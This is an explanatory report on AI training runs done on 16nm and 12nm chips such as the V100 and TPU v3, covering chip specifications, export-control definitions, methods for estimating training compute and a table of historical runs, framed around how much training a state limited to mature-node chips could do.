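# Large AI training runs on 16nm and 12nm chips, and what they show about mature-node compute today

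## Process nodes, training compute and why old runs matter

Between 2016 and 2021, AI laboratories trained several of the largest models of the day on 16-nanometre and 12-nanometre chips. Most of this work ran on two Nvidia graphics processors, the P100 (2016) and the V100 (2017), and on the second and third generations of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip. The best-known result is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020 and trained with about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Chipmakers have since advanced by several generations, and a laboratory with a free choice of hardware would not train a large model on these chips now. A government might do so if it could only buy or make older chips, and the old runs are evidence of how much AI training would be possible with them.

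### What a node name means

A chip factory prints and etches billions of transistors onto a wafer, a disc of silicon, then cuts the disc into pieces called dies. A *process node* is one generation of this manufacturing process. Chipmakers name nodes in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a newer node, whose chips fit more transistors into the same area and usually use less energy per operation.

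The number in a process node's name used to correspond roughly to the length of the gate, the electrode that switches a transistor on and off, but it is now a label. NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, acknowledged in its conditions for factory subsidies, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), that in recent generations gate length "can become disconnected from node size", and that on some advanced nodes the gate is longer than the name suggests. Gao, Yockey and Chertouh (2025), in *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips*, give the example of Intel's 22nm process, which has a gate pitch (the spacing from one gate to the next) of 90nm.

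The 16nm, 14nm and 12nm processes belong to one family. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that made the V100, sold a 16nm process and later a refined version called 12nm, while Intel and Samsung called their equivalents 14nm. "14nm-class" is a convenient term for all of them.

The family has newer transistors than the nodes before it and older lithography than the leading nodes that came later. In older *planar* transistors, the gate lies flat on top of the channel that carries the current. As the channel shrinks, the gate controls the current less well and some of it leaks. From the 16/14nm generation on, manufacturers used a design called the FinFET, in which the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. Lithography is the step that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The 14nm class uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength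 of 193nm, and gets finer detail by exposing the same layer more than once. Leading factories later adopted extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5nm, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

| Process family | Transistor | Lithography | An AI processor from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm and larger | Planar | DUV | Nvidia K80 (2014) |
| 16nm, 14nm, 12nm | FinFET | DUV | Nvidia P100 (2016), V100 (2017) |
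| 7nm | FinFET | DUV, later some EUV | Nvidia A100 (2020) |
| 5nm and smaller | FinFET, then gate-all-around | EUV | Nvidia H100 (2022) |

### Whether 16nm is "mature"

Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* notes that the chip industry calls older processes mature, legacy, trailing edge or foundational. These terms have no agreed cutoff, and US regulators place the 14nm class clearly outside their definition of mature.

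The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises chip factories in the United States and restricts what the recipients may build in China and a few other countries, with exceptions for "legacy" chips. The Commerce Department's definition, in the *Legacy semiconductor* section of the Code of Federal Regulations (text of June 2026), covers logic chips of the 28nm generation or older and excludes anything with FinFET transistors. The V100 is excluded because it uses FinFETs. Its packaging would probably exclude it as well, because the section also leaves out chips with advanced three-dimensional packaging, such as dies joined by vertical wires through the silicon, and the V100's memory stacks use such wires.

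In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, began to require a licence for goods that an exporter knows will go to certain chip factories in China. The criterion for logic chips is a non-planar transistor or a node of "16/14 nanometers or less", according to the law firm summary in Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022). Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) defines non-planar as FinFET or its successor, gate-all-around. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau reasons that chips from more advanced nodes run faster and compute more efficiently, which helps with weapons design, surveillance and military AI. The controls therefore treated the V100's process as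 advanced five years after the chip went on sale.

The definitions of legacy and advanced leave a gap between them, and a planar 22nm process, which is an improved 28nm process, seems to fall in it. Companies asked NIST to count such derivatives as legacy, but it refused, saying that a firm could use one to expand in the way Congress wanted to prevent.

For secret AI compute, a factory's needs matter more than the name of the category. Here, a *mature node* is a process several generations behind the leading one that a manufacturer can run without EUV machines. The 14nm class meets both conditions, though it is still difficult to run well. The boundary of the category is unclear. Rhodium Group describes how SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, used DUV equipment to make 7nm phone processors for Huawei, which is why US officials have found it hard to separate tools for advanced chips from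 tools for older ones.

### Measuring a training run

Training a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers. One such operation on numbers with a fractional part is a *floating-point operation*, or FLOP, and the usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP. FLOP/s, floating-point operations *per second*, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. People often confuse the two, partly because many papers write "FLOPS" for either. The petaflop/s-day also measures total operations. It is the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

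The training compute reported for a run depends partly on how operations are counted. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one fused instruction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute, counts this instruction as two FLOP, as chip specifications do (Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes its methods). An analyst who counts it as one will report half the compute for the same run.

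A chip's *peak rate*, given on the manufacturer's data sheet, is the FLOP/s it would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. No chip achieves this over a whole run, because units wait for data from memory, chips wait for one another across the network, and machines break down. The *sustained rate* is what a chip delivers over the real run, and *utilisation* is the sustained rate divided by the peak. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large distributed runs at around 30 to 50%. Regulators often use the peak because they can find it in a chip's specification. In 2022, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer by its "maximum theoretical" capacity within a given volume. A cluster of old chips and a cluster of new ones could both meet such a definition but complete quite different amounts of training.

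The peak also depends on how many bits each number takes up. Before 2019, most laboratories trained in 32-bit numbers. Using 16-bit numbers halves memory and data traffic, and chips from the V100 on have special units that multiply them far faster, but rounding errors build up over millions of small updates. In *mixed precision* training, the chip therefore does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits and keeps some values, such as the master copy of the model, in 32. Compute estimates can be far off when the format is unknown. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on a single V100, but its developers did not report the precision. Epoch AI estimates that this gap alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

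Memory strongly affects utilisation. A processor without good memory might have respectable specifications but train models slowly. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies mounted beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of short wires, which deliver data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. The P100, the V100 and the TPUs of the same years all had it. US regulators now treat HBM as a marker of an AI chip. Since 2023, a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors has counted as a warning sign for any factory that receives the order. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, a December 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, put new controls on some types of HBM. For a chip builder with older equipment, obtaining HBM is a separate obstacle from making the processor.

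To add up different chips, analysts convert them to *H100-equivalents*, named after Nvidia's 2022 processor. The simplest conversion uses the 16-bit peak rate. The H100 reaches about 990 trillion FLOP/s and the V100 reaches 125 trillion, so a V100 is about one eighth of an H100, and 8,000 V100s make about 1,000 H100-equivalents. This conversion leaves out memory, networking and electricity, and 8,000 chips are harder to coordinate than 1,000, so the figure probably overstates what the older cluster can do.

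### Two ways to estimate a run

When a laboratory does not publish the compute for a model, outsiders have two standard methods. The first starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words that it reads. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result once, which is 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula assumes a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only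 some of them at a time, the formula should count only the active parameters.

The shortcut is an approximation. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count for the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most later language models follow, is 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP. For the same 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, the shortcut gives about 9.6 × 10^18, which is more than a third too high. Most of the gap comes from the embedding tables, whose parameters the model looks up rather than multiplies. These tables were a large share of that small model but are a very small share of large ones, so the shortcut becomes more accurate as models grow.

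The second method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × time × peak rate × utilisation

Epoch AI's example of estimating training compute from hardware use involves the V100. OpenAI reported that it trained the largest version of ImageGPT, an image-generation model, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. At 125 trillion FLOP/s per V100, 86,400 seconds a day and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, it would be 1.35 × 10^22. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method nearly always requires a guess at utilisation. If utilisation is the only unknown, Epoch still considers the estimate accurate to within a factor of three.

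When a laboratory discloses enough for both methods, dividing the FLOP from the first formula by chips × time × peak rate gives the utilisation it achieved, so there is no need to guess it. This matters particularly for old runs, because the utilisation of a V100 cluster in 2020 is one of the few quantities that can be used directly in an estimate for a future cluster. A thousand V100s at 30% utilisation do about 10^23 FLOP in a month.

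### Why an agreement would turn on old chips

If governments agree to limit the size of AI training runs, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that inspectors track AI chips and their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres, because hidden sites are hard to detect, many small sites can increasingly train one model together, and few factories make the chips. A state that meant to cheat could make its own chips to avoid having them counted. It would probably begin with an older process, since the newest ones depend on EUV machines from a single supplier whose customers are easy to list. The runs of 2016 to 2021 are the only substantial public record of large-scale training on chips of that class, so an estimate of how much training such a state could do has to start from them.

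Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting system in which a data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors would check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. This check uses the hardware formula in reverse, so it would miss any chip left off the register. Scher and Thiergart also expect that an agreement would class some chips as AI chips and exempt the rest, as US export controls do, and they warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could combine for one large run. If the threshold for AI chips were set too high, V100-type clusters would be exempt and nobody would need to hide them.

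A secret factory may not be the most likely route. NIST thought it "unlikely that such expansions would go unnoticed", since new capacity takes expensive equipment and several years to build. But that judgement was about subsidised companies that the trade press watches, and a state trying to hide a plant would behave differently. Regulators now also favour the process node as a test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that chip designers can misstate performance, while a contract factory can immediately verify which process it is running. This test depends on the factory's operator wanting to comply, which a state running a covert plant would not.

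Five kinds of evidence bear on what the state could train:

- The specifications of the P100, the V100 and the TPUs fix the peak rate and the memory of each chip. They set a ceiling on any estimate.
- Laboratories' own accounts establish that somebody completed a run of a given size on such hardware. Laboratories mostly publish their successes, and they often leave out the number of chips or the days.
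- Throughput measurements, in which engineers time training on V100 machines, give utilisation directly. The tests tend to be short and well tuned, so the numbers may be better than a months-long run would manage.
- Equal-compute comparisons train models with older and newer methods on the same number of FLOP. They are the way to carry a 2020 result forward, because a state that started now would use today's methods. Some of those methods may depend on features that older chips lack.
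- Production records, meaning wafer output and *yield* (the share of dies on a wafer that work), bear on whether a builder could make enough chips in the first place. Nvidia and Google bought theirs from an experienced manufacturer with open access to foreign equipment, which a covert programme would not have.

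## What the chips' specifications allowed

A chip's specification is the easiest evidence to check, because the manufacturer publishes it and it applies to every copy of the chip. It can show that a training run was too large for a given number of chips in a given time. At their 16-bit peak, 1,000 V100s would take about 28 days to perform the 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, so they could not have trained it in two weeks. A thousand P100s would have needed at least 164 days.

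How close a laboratory comes to a chip's peak performance depends partly on software, which can improve while the hardware stays the same. In his 2023 talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, reported that the company's A100 chips trained up to 2.5 times faster after about two and a half years of software work. His slides also contain the best-known estimate of how much of Nvidia's progress came from newer manufacturing processes.

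### The four chips

The Nvidia figures below come from the company's V100 white paper (Nvidia, 2017) and its P100 product page. The TPU figures come mainly from Google engineers' accounts in Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) and in *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020).

| | P100 | V100 | TPU v2 | TPU v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 16nm | 12nm | 16nm | 16nm |
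| Die area (mm²) | 610 | 815 | under 625 | under 700 |
| Transistors (billion) | 15.3 | 21.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Clock (MHz) | 1,480 | 1,530 | 700 | 940 |
| 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 21.2 | 125 | 46 | 123 |
| 32-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 10.6 | 15.7 | about 3 | about 4 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 732 | 900 | about 700 | about 900 |
| Power limit (watts) | 300 | 300 | 280 | 450 |
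| Links to other chips (GB/s, both directions) | 160 | 300 | about 500 | about 650 |

The first TPU, a 2015 chip that could run models but not train them, had ordinary memory with a bandwidth of 34 GB/s, according to *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Google's move to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) raised that about twentyfold.

Memory bandwidth grew more slowly than arithmetic speed from the P100 to the V100. At peak arithmetic speed, the P100 can move about 35 bytes to or from memory for every thousand 16-bit operations, and the V100 about 7. To run the V100 near its peak, software therefore has to reuse each number many more times before fetching another.

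Nvidia's and Google's links differ in layout as well as speed. Nvidia's NVLink connects the chips inside one server, and traffic between servers goes over a slower data-centre network. Google put a router on every TPU and wired each chip directly to four neighbours, in a grid whose edges wrap round. A TPU v2 grid had 256 chips and a combined peak of 11.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and a TPU v3 grid had 1,024 chips and a combined peak of more than 100 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

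Operators can also run a chip below its power limit. Nvidia says the V100 is most efficient at perhaps 50 to 60% of its limit, where it still reaches 75 to 85% of its maximum performance. An operator with plenty of chips but little electricity would get about 1.4 times as much work per joule this way.

The hardware review site Gamers Nexus expected a V100 to sell for roughly $18,000 at launch, which works out to about 7 billion FLOP/s of peak 16-bit performance per dollar.

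### What a tensor core does

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry of the result is a sum of products, which the chip computes using fused multiply-adds. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 of them.

An ordinary GPU core does multiply-adds one at a time. For each one, the chip fetches and decodes an instruction, reads three numbers from nearby storage, does the arithmetic and writes back the total. In Dally's figures, which use energies for a 45nm process, a 16-bit multiply-add uses 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the fetching and decoding take 30, so about 95% of the energy goes to overhead.

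A *tensor core*, the unit that Nvidia added in the V100, multiplies two 4×4 blocks of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third block of running totals. It does all 64 multiply-adds as one operation, in a single clock cycle. Dally puts the arithmetic of this larger instruction at 110 picojoules, with the same 30 picojoules of overhead, so the overhead falls to about a fifth of the total. The energy per multiply-add drops from about 31 picojoules to a little over 2.

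The V100's advertised speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s comes from its 640 tensor cores, each doing 64 multiply-adds per cycle at 1.53 billion cycles per second. Each multiply-add counts as two FLOP.

The tensor core works in mixed precision, multiplying in 16 bits and adding in 32. By Dally's figures, a 16-bit floating-point multiplier takes less than a quarter of the area and less than a third of the energy of a 32-bit one, so far more of them fit in the same space.

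### What a systolic array does

Google reached nearly the same peak with a different design. A *systolic array* is a grid of simple cells, each with a multiplier and an adder, where every cell passes its numbers to the next one. TPU v2 and v3 use arrays of 128 by 128 cells, which work as follows:

1. The chip loads a block of the model's weights, one into each cell, where they stay.
2. Input numbers enter along one edge and move one cell further on every clock cycle.
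3. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its stored weight, adds the product to a total arriving from its neighbour, and hands both numbers on.
4. Finished totals leave along another edge.

When the array is full, it does 16,384 multiply-adds per cycle but takes in only 128 new inputs and sends out 128 totals. The chip reads each input from storage once and uses it 128 times. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, estimates that the 256 by 256 array of the first TPU cut the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold. The cells need no control logic of their own, and the wires between them are short.

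A TPU v2 has two cores with one array each. Each array has 16,384 units that do 2 FLOP per cycle, so at 700 million cycles a second the chip's peak is 46 trillion FLOP/s.

A larger array does more arithmetic for each number moved in or out, but small matrices leave part of it idle. Norrie and colleagues compared designs with equal total arithmetic and found that four 128 by 128 arrays achieved 1.6 times the utilisation of one 256 by 256 array. Sixteen 64 by 64 arrays achieved only 1.7 times and would have taken up more of the chip. Tensor cores are small enough to avoid most of this idleness, but a chip built from them has to issue many more instructions.

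Google's arrays also use a different 16-bit format. The standard one, fp16, has 5 bits for the exponent, which sets the range of sizes a number can have, and 10 for the digits. Google's bfloat16, or bf16, has 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the digits, so it covers the same range as a 32-bit number with fewer digits. Jouppi recalls that Google's software already stored 32-bit numbers in this format to save space, so models gave the same results on the TPU as elsewhere. Training in fp16 on a V100 requires loss scaling, in which software multiplies the gradients (the computed corrections to the model) by a large constant so that small ones do not round to zero. A bf16 multiplier is also about half the size of an fp16 one, because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits.

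### Where the gains came from

The V100's peak 16-bit throughput was 5.9 times the P100's. Nvidia moved from TSMC's 16nm process to its 12nm process between the two chips, but transistor density rose only 3%, from 25.1 million to 25.9 million transistors per square millimetre. TPU v3 had 2.7 times the peak throughput of TPU v2 on the same 16nm process.

| Source of the gain in 16-bit peak | P100 to V100 | TPU v2 to v3 |
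|---|---|---|
| More units of the same kind | 1.43 | 2 |
| Faster clock | 1.03 | 1.34 |
| New kind of arithmetic unit | 4 | none |
| Total | 5.9 | 2.7 |

The V100's larger die accounts for most of the 1.43. Nvidia made the die a third bigger than the P100's and fitted 5,120 ordinary cores on it, up from 3,584. Nobody could repeat that step because, as Gamers Nexus pointed out, the V100's 815 mm² was already close to TSMC's reticle limit, the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once.

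The tensor cores account for the factor of four. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* lists both chips' ordinary cores as running 16-bit arithmetic at twice their 32-bit rate. Without tensor cores, a V100 would therefore have reached about 31 trillion FLOP/s instead of 125 trillion.

Nvidia marketed the V100 as 12 times as fast as the P100, but that figure includes a change of precision. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018), a slide deck by an Nvidia engineer, lists speedups of 12 times for training and 6 times for inference (running a finished model), both based on the same V100 rate. The training figure compares the V100 in 16 bits with the P100 in 32 bits, so a factor of two comes from lower precision. The P100 could already provide that gain for software that worked with 16-bit numbers.

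Google's gain came from using the space better. Jouppi explains that the engineers could make only limited changes to TPU v3's logic because most of the team was still getting TPU v2 to work, so they improved the physical layout to fit a second matrix unit into each core. The die grew by only 6%. In The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team*, the engineers call TPU v3 a "mid-life kicker" and credit its faster clock to pipeline tuning. The changes also raised the power limit from 280 to 450 watts, and TPU v3 was the first TPU to need water cooling.

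Measured speedups were smaller than these gains in peak performance. Norrie and colleagues found that TPU v3 was on average about 1.8 times as fast as v2, both on standard benchmarks and on Google's production models. That is between the 2.7-fold gain in peak arithmetic and the 1.3-fold gain in memory bandwidth, as expected if memory bandwidth limited some of the work. In Nvidia's tests of matrix multiplication alone, the V100 was a little over 9 times faster than the P100, compared with 12 times at peak.

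An inspector who knows only that a factory runs a 14nm-class process could misjudge the peak rate of its chips by a factor of several. Two chips with nearly the same density and the same power limit differed sixfold in peak rate because one had tensor cores, which are units built for matrix multiplication. The inspector would also need to know the chip's design, and anyone designing a chip now knows about matrix units.

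### How much the process contributed

Dally's breakdown covers Nvidia's gains over about a decade, from the K20X in 2012 to the H100. Peak inference speed on one chip rose from 3.94 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second, or about a thousandfold. He attributes the gain to four causes:

- about 16 times from shorter number formats, from 32-bit down to 8-bit
- about 12.5 times from instructions that do more work each, such as the tensor core's
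- about 2.5 times from the manufacturing process, which went from 28nm to 5nm
- about 2 times from sparsity, meaning hardware that skips multiplications by zero

Taken at face value, this is very encouraging for a builder with old equipment. Only 2.5 of the thousand would be out of reach.

The thousandfold gain is nearer 250 times for training. The H100's 4,000 trillion operations per second is for 8-bit numbers with half the weights set to zero, which suits inference better than training. In 16 bits and without the zeros, it does about 1,000 trillion. How the gain is divided among causes is also partly a matter of choice. The Next Platform, reporting on Dally's analysis, gives 2.5 times for process and clock speed together, 4 times for precision and 100 times for architecture. This split has the same total but shifts a factor of four from the number format to the architecture.

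The larger problem is that the process factor seems to leave out the extra transistors. AnandTech lists the 28nm chip behind the K20X at 7.1 billion transistors on 552 mm². The H100 has about 80 billion on 814 mm², more than seven times the density. At the old density, an H100 would need about 6,200 mm² of silicon, several times the reticle limit. Dally's breakdown attributes the work done by the arithmetic units for complex instructions to the instructions themselves, but those units take up chip area. The V100's tensor cores, for example, contain 40,960 multiply-add units.

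Nvidia's 28nm M40 and 16nm P100 make a cleaner comparison, because their dies are almost the same size (601 and 610 mm²). The P100 has nearly twice as many transistors (15.3 billion, up from 8 billion) and a clock a third faster, but its peak 32-bit speed is only 1.56 times as high. Nvidia used many of the added transistors for other things, mainly 64-bit arithmetic for scientific computing, which rose from 0.21 to 5.3 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia's developer post about the P100 likewise credits the 16nm process with "more features, higher performance". A new process saves space and energy, but how much of that becomes faster training depends on the chip's design.

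Dally's figure of 2.5 therefore measures fairly well how much faster transistors became, but it is a poor guide to what a builder loses by staying on an old node. A builder who stays at 12nm and copies the V100 loses little, because that design needs no more density than 12nm provides. The loss grows with each later chip the builder tries to match.

### Which newer designs would work at 12nm

Number formats are the easiest newer feature to bring to older processes, because they change the arithmetic units and need no extra transistor density. TPU v2, a 16nm chip, already used bf16. The H100 added 8-bit floating point (FP8), which raises its peak from 1,000 to 2,000 trillion FLOP/s without sparsity. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported training its V3 model (2024) mostly in FP8, so the format works for large runs.

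12nm tensor cores can do 8-bit integer arithmetic at double speed. Jouppi and colleagues list the T4, a 12nm Nvidia inference chip, as doing twice as many 8-bit integer operations per second as 16-bit floating-point ones. Dally's chart puts the Quadro RTX 8000, another 12nm chip, at 261 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about double the V100's 16-bit rate. Integers are a poor fit for training, which Norrie and colleagues found needs a wider range of values than 8-bit integers cover. FP8 gets that range by using some of its bits for an exponent. The change to the circuit is modest, and a V100-sized FP8 chip at 12nm could plausibly peak at around 250 trillion FLOP/s.

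Memory bandwidth would probably be sufficient for this. FP8 doubles the number of operations but halves the data each one needs, so traffic to memory at full speed stays about the same.

The V100's tensor cores accept only 16-bit inputs, so FP8 would help a state that makes new chips but not one that has stockpiled old ones. FP8 also would not narrow the gap with current hardware, since an H100 running in FP8 is still about eight times as fast as the hypothetical 12nm chip.

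A chip built only for training could also leave out hardware that the V100 includes for other work. The V100 has 2,560 cores for 64-bit arithmetic and 320 texture units for graphics, and neither helps to train a language model. TPU v3 has almost the same 16-bit peak with less than half the transistors. A training-only chip could use the space for more matrix units until power, cooling or memory bandwidth became the limit. TPU v3's 450 watts suggests that power would be an early limit.

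Some of the later gains help training less. Structured sparsity in the A100 and H100 requires knowing which half of the weights can be zero, and this is usually not known until late in training. The matrix units have little room to become more energy-efficient, because overhead is already down to about a fifth of the tensor core's energy use, and removing all of it would improve efficiency by less than 1.3 times. Dally's proposals for 4-bit and logarithmic numbers are mainly for inference.

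Fitting more onto one chip does require density. At the V100's density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover about 3,100 mm², nearly four times the area of the V100's die. A builder could split the design over several dies, but moving numbers between dies takes more energy and time than keeping them on one. Large on-chip memories are also harder to fit at lower density. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number takes 640 picojoules from off-chip memory, 50 from large on-chip memory and 5 from small memory beside the arithmetic unit. The H100 can work with about half as many bytes per operation from HBM as the V100, partly because it has room to keep more data on the chip.

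Chips made on older nodes also use more electricity for the same work. Eight V100s, which make one H100-equivalent, have a combined power limit of 2,400 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. Part of the difference comes from the H100's better design, which a 12nm chipmaker could copy, and part comes from smaller transistors that take less energy to switch and can't be made at 12nm. Nvidia does not publish how much each contributes.

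## Training runs the laboratories reported, 2017 to 2023

The laboratories' papers report how much computation some clusters of these chips performed. The table ranks the best-known large runs on 16nm and 12nm chips, with a few smaller ones for comparison.

| Run | Chip | Number of chips | Days | Model and training | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, language model (DeepMind, 2021) | TPU v3 | 4,096 | 38 | 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 6.3 × 10^23 |
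| LaMDA, dialogue model (Google, 2022) | TPU v3 | 1,024 | 58 | 137 billion parameters | about 3.6 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3, language model (OpenAI, 2020) | V100 | not stated by OpenAI | not stated by OpenAI | 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II player (DeepMind, 2019) | TPU v3 | 384 or 1,536 | 44 | 12 agents | 0.5 to 3.6 × 10^23 |
| ESM-2, protein model (Meta, 2022) | V100 | 512 | about 60 | 15 billion parameters | about 10^23 |
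| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 player (OpenAI, 2019) | P100 | 480 to 1,536 | 180 | 159 million parameters | 6.7 × 10^22 (learning only) |
| RedPajama-INCITE, language model (Together, 2023) | V100 | 3,072 | not stated | 7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | about 4 × 10^22 |
| DALL-E, image generator (OpenAI, 2021) | V100 | 1,024 | not stated | 12 billion parameters, 430,000 steps | about 4 × 10^22 |
| T5, language model (Google, 2019) | TPU v3 | 512 | 20 | 11 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | about 4 × 10^22 |
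| CLIP, largest version, image classifier (OpenAI, 2021) | V100 | 592 | 18 | 400 million image-text pairs | about 3.5 × 10^22 |
| Megatron-LM, language model (Nvidia, 2019) | V100 | 512 | about 9 | 8.3 billion parameters | about 8 × 10^21 |
| BERT, language model (Google, 2018) | TPU, probably v2 | 64 | 4 | 340 million parameters | about 3 × 10^20 |
| AlphaZero, Go player (DeepMind, 2017) | TPU v2 | 64 | 1.4 | 700,000 steps | under 4 × 10^20 (learning only) |

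The developers published the totals for Gopher, GPT-3 and OpenAI Five. The others are estimates from the two formulas, assuming 30% utilisation in the hardware formula where the actual figure was unknown. These estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or three, so the order of the middle rows means little, though the top row is more certain.

### Systems that learned by playing games

Three of these runs used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In each, some chips ran the network to play games, and others, the *learners*, used the results to adjust the network. The usual compute total covers only the learners.

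AlphaZero, from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the networks, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 board positions each. The Go run reached step 165,000 after 8 hours, so at that rate the whole run would have taken about 34 hours. The 64 second-generation TPUs could do at most 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP in that time.

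The 5,000 first-generation TPUs that played the games had a combined peak of about 4.6 × 10^17 8-bit integer operations per second, more than 150 times the learners' peak. TSMC made these TPUs on a 28nm process, so most of AlphaZero's arithmetic ran on chips a generation older than the 14nm class. A builder short of newer chips could divide the work the same way, but the method would work poorly for large language models because the first TPU's 34 GB/s of memory bandwidth would make it very slow at running one.

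OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-a-side video game Dota 2, beat the world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the learning had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute by then, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. They counted the operations in one training step with a software tool and multiplied by the number of steps and GPUs, so the total does not depend on an assumed utilisation rate.

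OpenAI listed 256 P100s and 128,000 processor cores for an early version of its Dota 2 bot, and The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* gave the same numbers on 25 June 2018. The run that Berner and colleagues counted began five days later and used between 480 and 1,536 GPUs for learning. It probably continued on P100s, at least at first, but the chip is less certain than the total.

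OpenAI then trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch. The run used 512 GPUs for learning and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute between 18 May and 12 July 2019, an average of about 5.3 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. If the GPUs were P100s, they sustained a quarter of their 16-bit peak, or half of their 32-bit peak. The network was mostly an LSTM, an older design than the transformers in current language models, so the figure is only a rough guide to how fast P100s would train today's models.

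DeepMind's AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players of the strategy game StarCraft II, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. DeepMind trained twelve agents against one another for 44 days, each on 32 third-generation TPUs.

DeepMind's TPU counts could refer to chips or to boards of four chips, because people use "TPU" for both. Google rents out its second- and third-generation TPUs as these boards. The AlphaZero preprint, for example, gave 64 second-generation TPUs for learning, while the version published in *Science* a year later gave 16. The two figures are for the same hardware if the later one counts boards.

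For AlphaStar, the two readings give 384 or 1,536 chips. The larger number is more likely, because DeepMind also described a learner with 128 TPU cores for each agent. That is 64 chips, more than the 32 per agent in the smaller reading. The 1,536 chips could have done 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP at peak, or 2.2 to 3.6 × 10^23 at 30 to 50% utilisation, and about half of them were playing games rather than learning. AlphaStar's training run may therefore have been as large as GPT-3's was a year later.

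### BERT, T5, CLIP and DALL-E

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model that learns to fill in missing words and can then be adapted to tasks such as answering questions. Google trained the larger version on 64 TPU chips in four days, which comes to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 30% of the TPU v2's peak. Gopher took roughly 2,000 times as much just over two years later. Nearly all of the increase came from using more chips for longer, since a TPU v3 has less than three times the peak of a TPU v2.

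Google's next large language model, T5, appeared in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Its largest version has 11 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. The usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is too high because each token passes through only one half of T5, either the encoder that reads the input or the decoder that writes the output. Correcting for this gives about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is consistent with the hardware, since 512 TPU v3 chips running for 20 days could do 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP at peak, which implies a utilisation of about 37%.

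OpenAI trained CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, on V100s. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its training set of 400 million pairs. The largest ResNet version, an older design, took 592 V100s for 18 days, and the largest vision transformer version took 256 V100s for 12 days. The transformer gave better results with less than a third of the chip-days, so a builder starting now would know to skip the ResNet.

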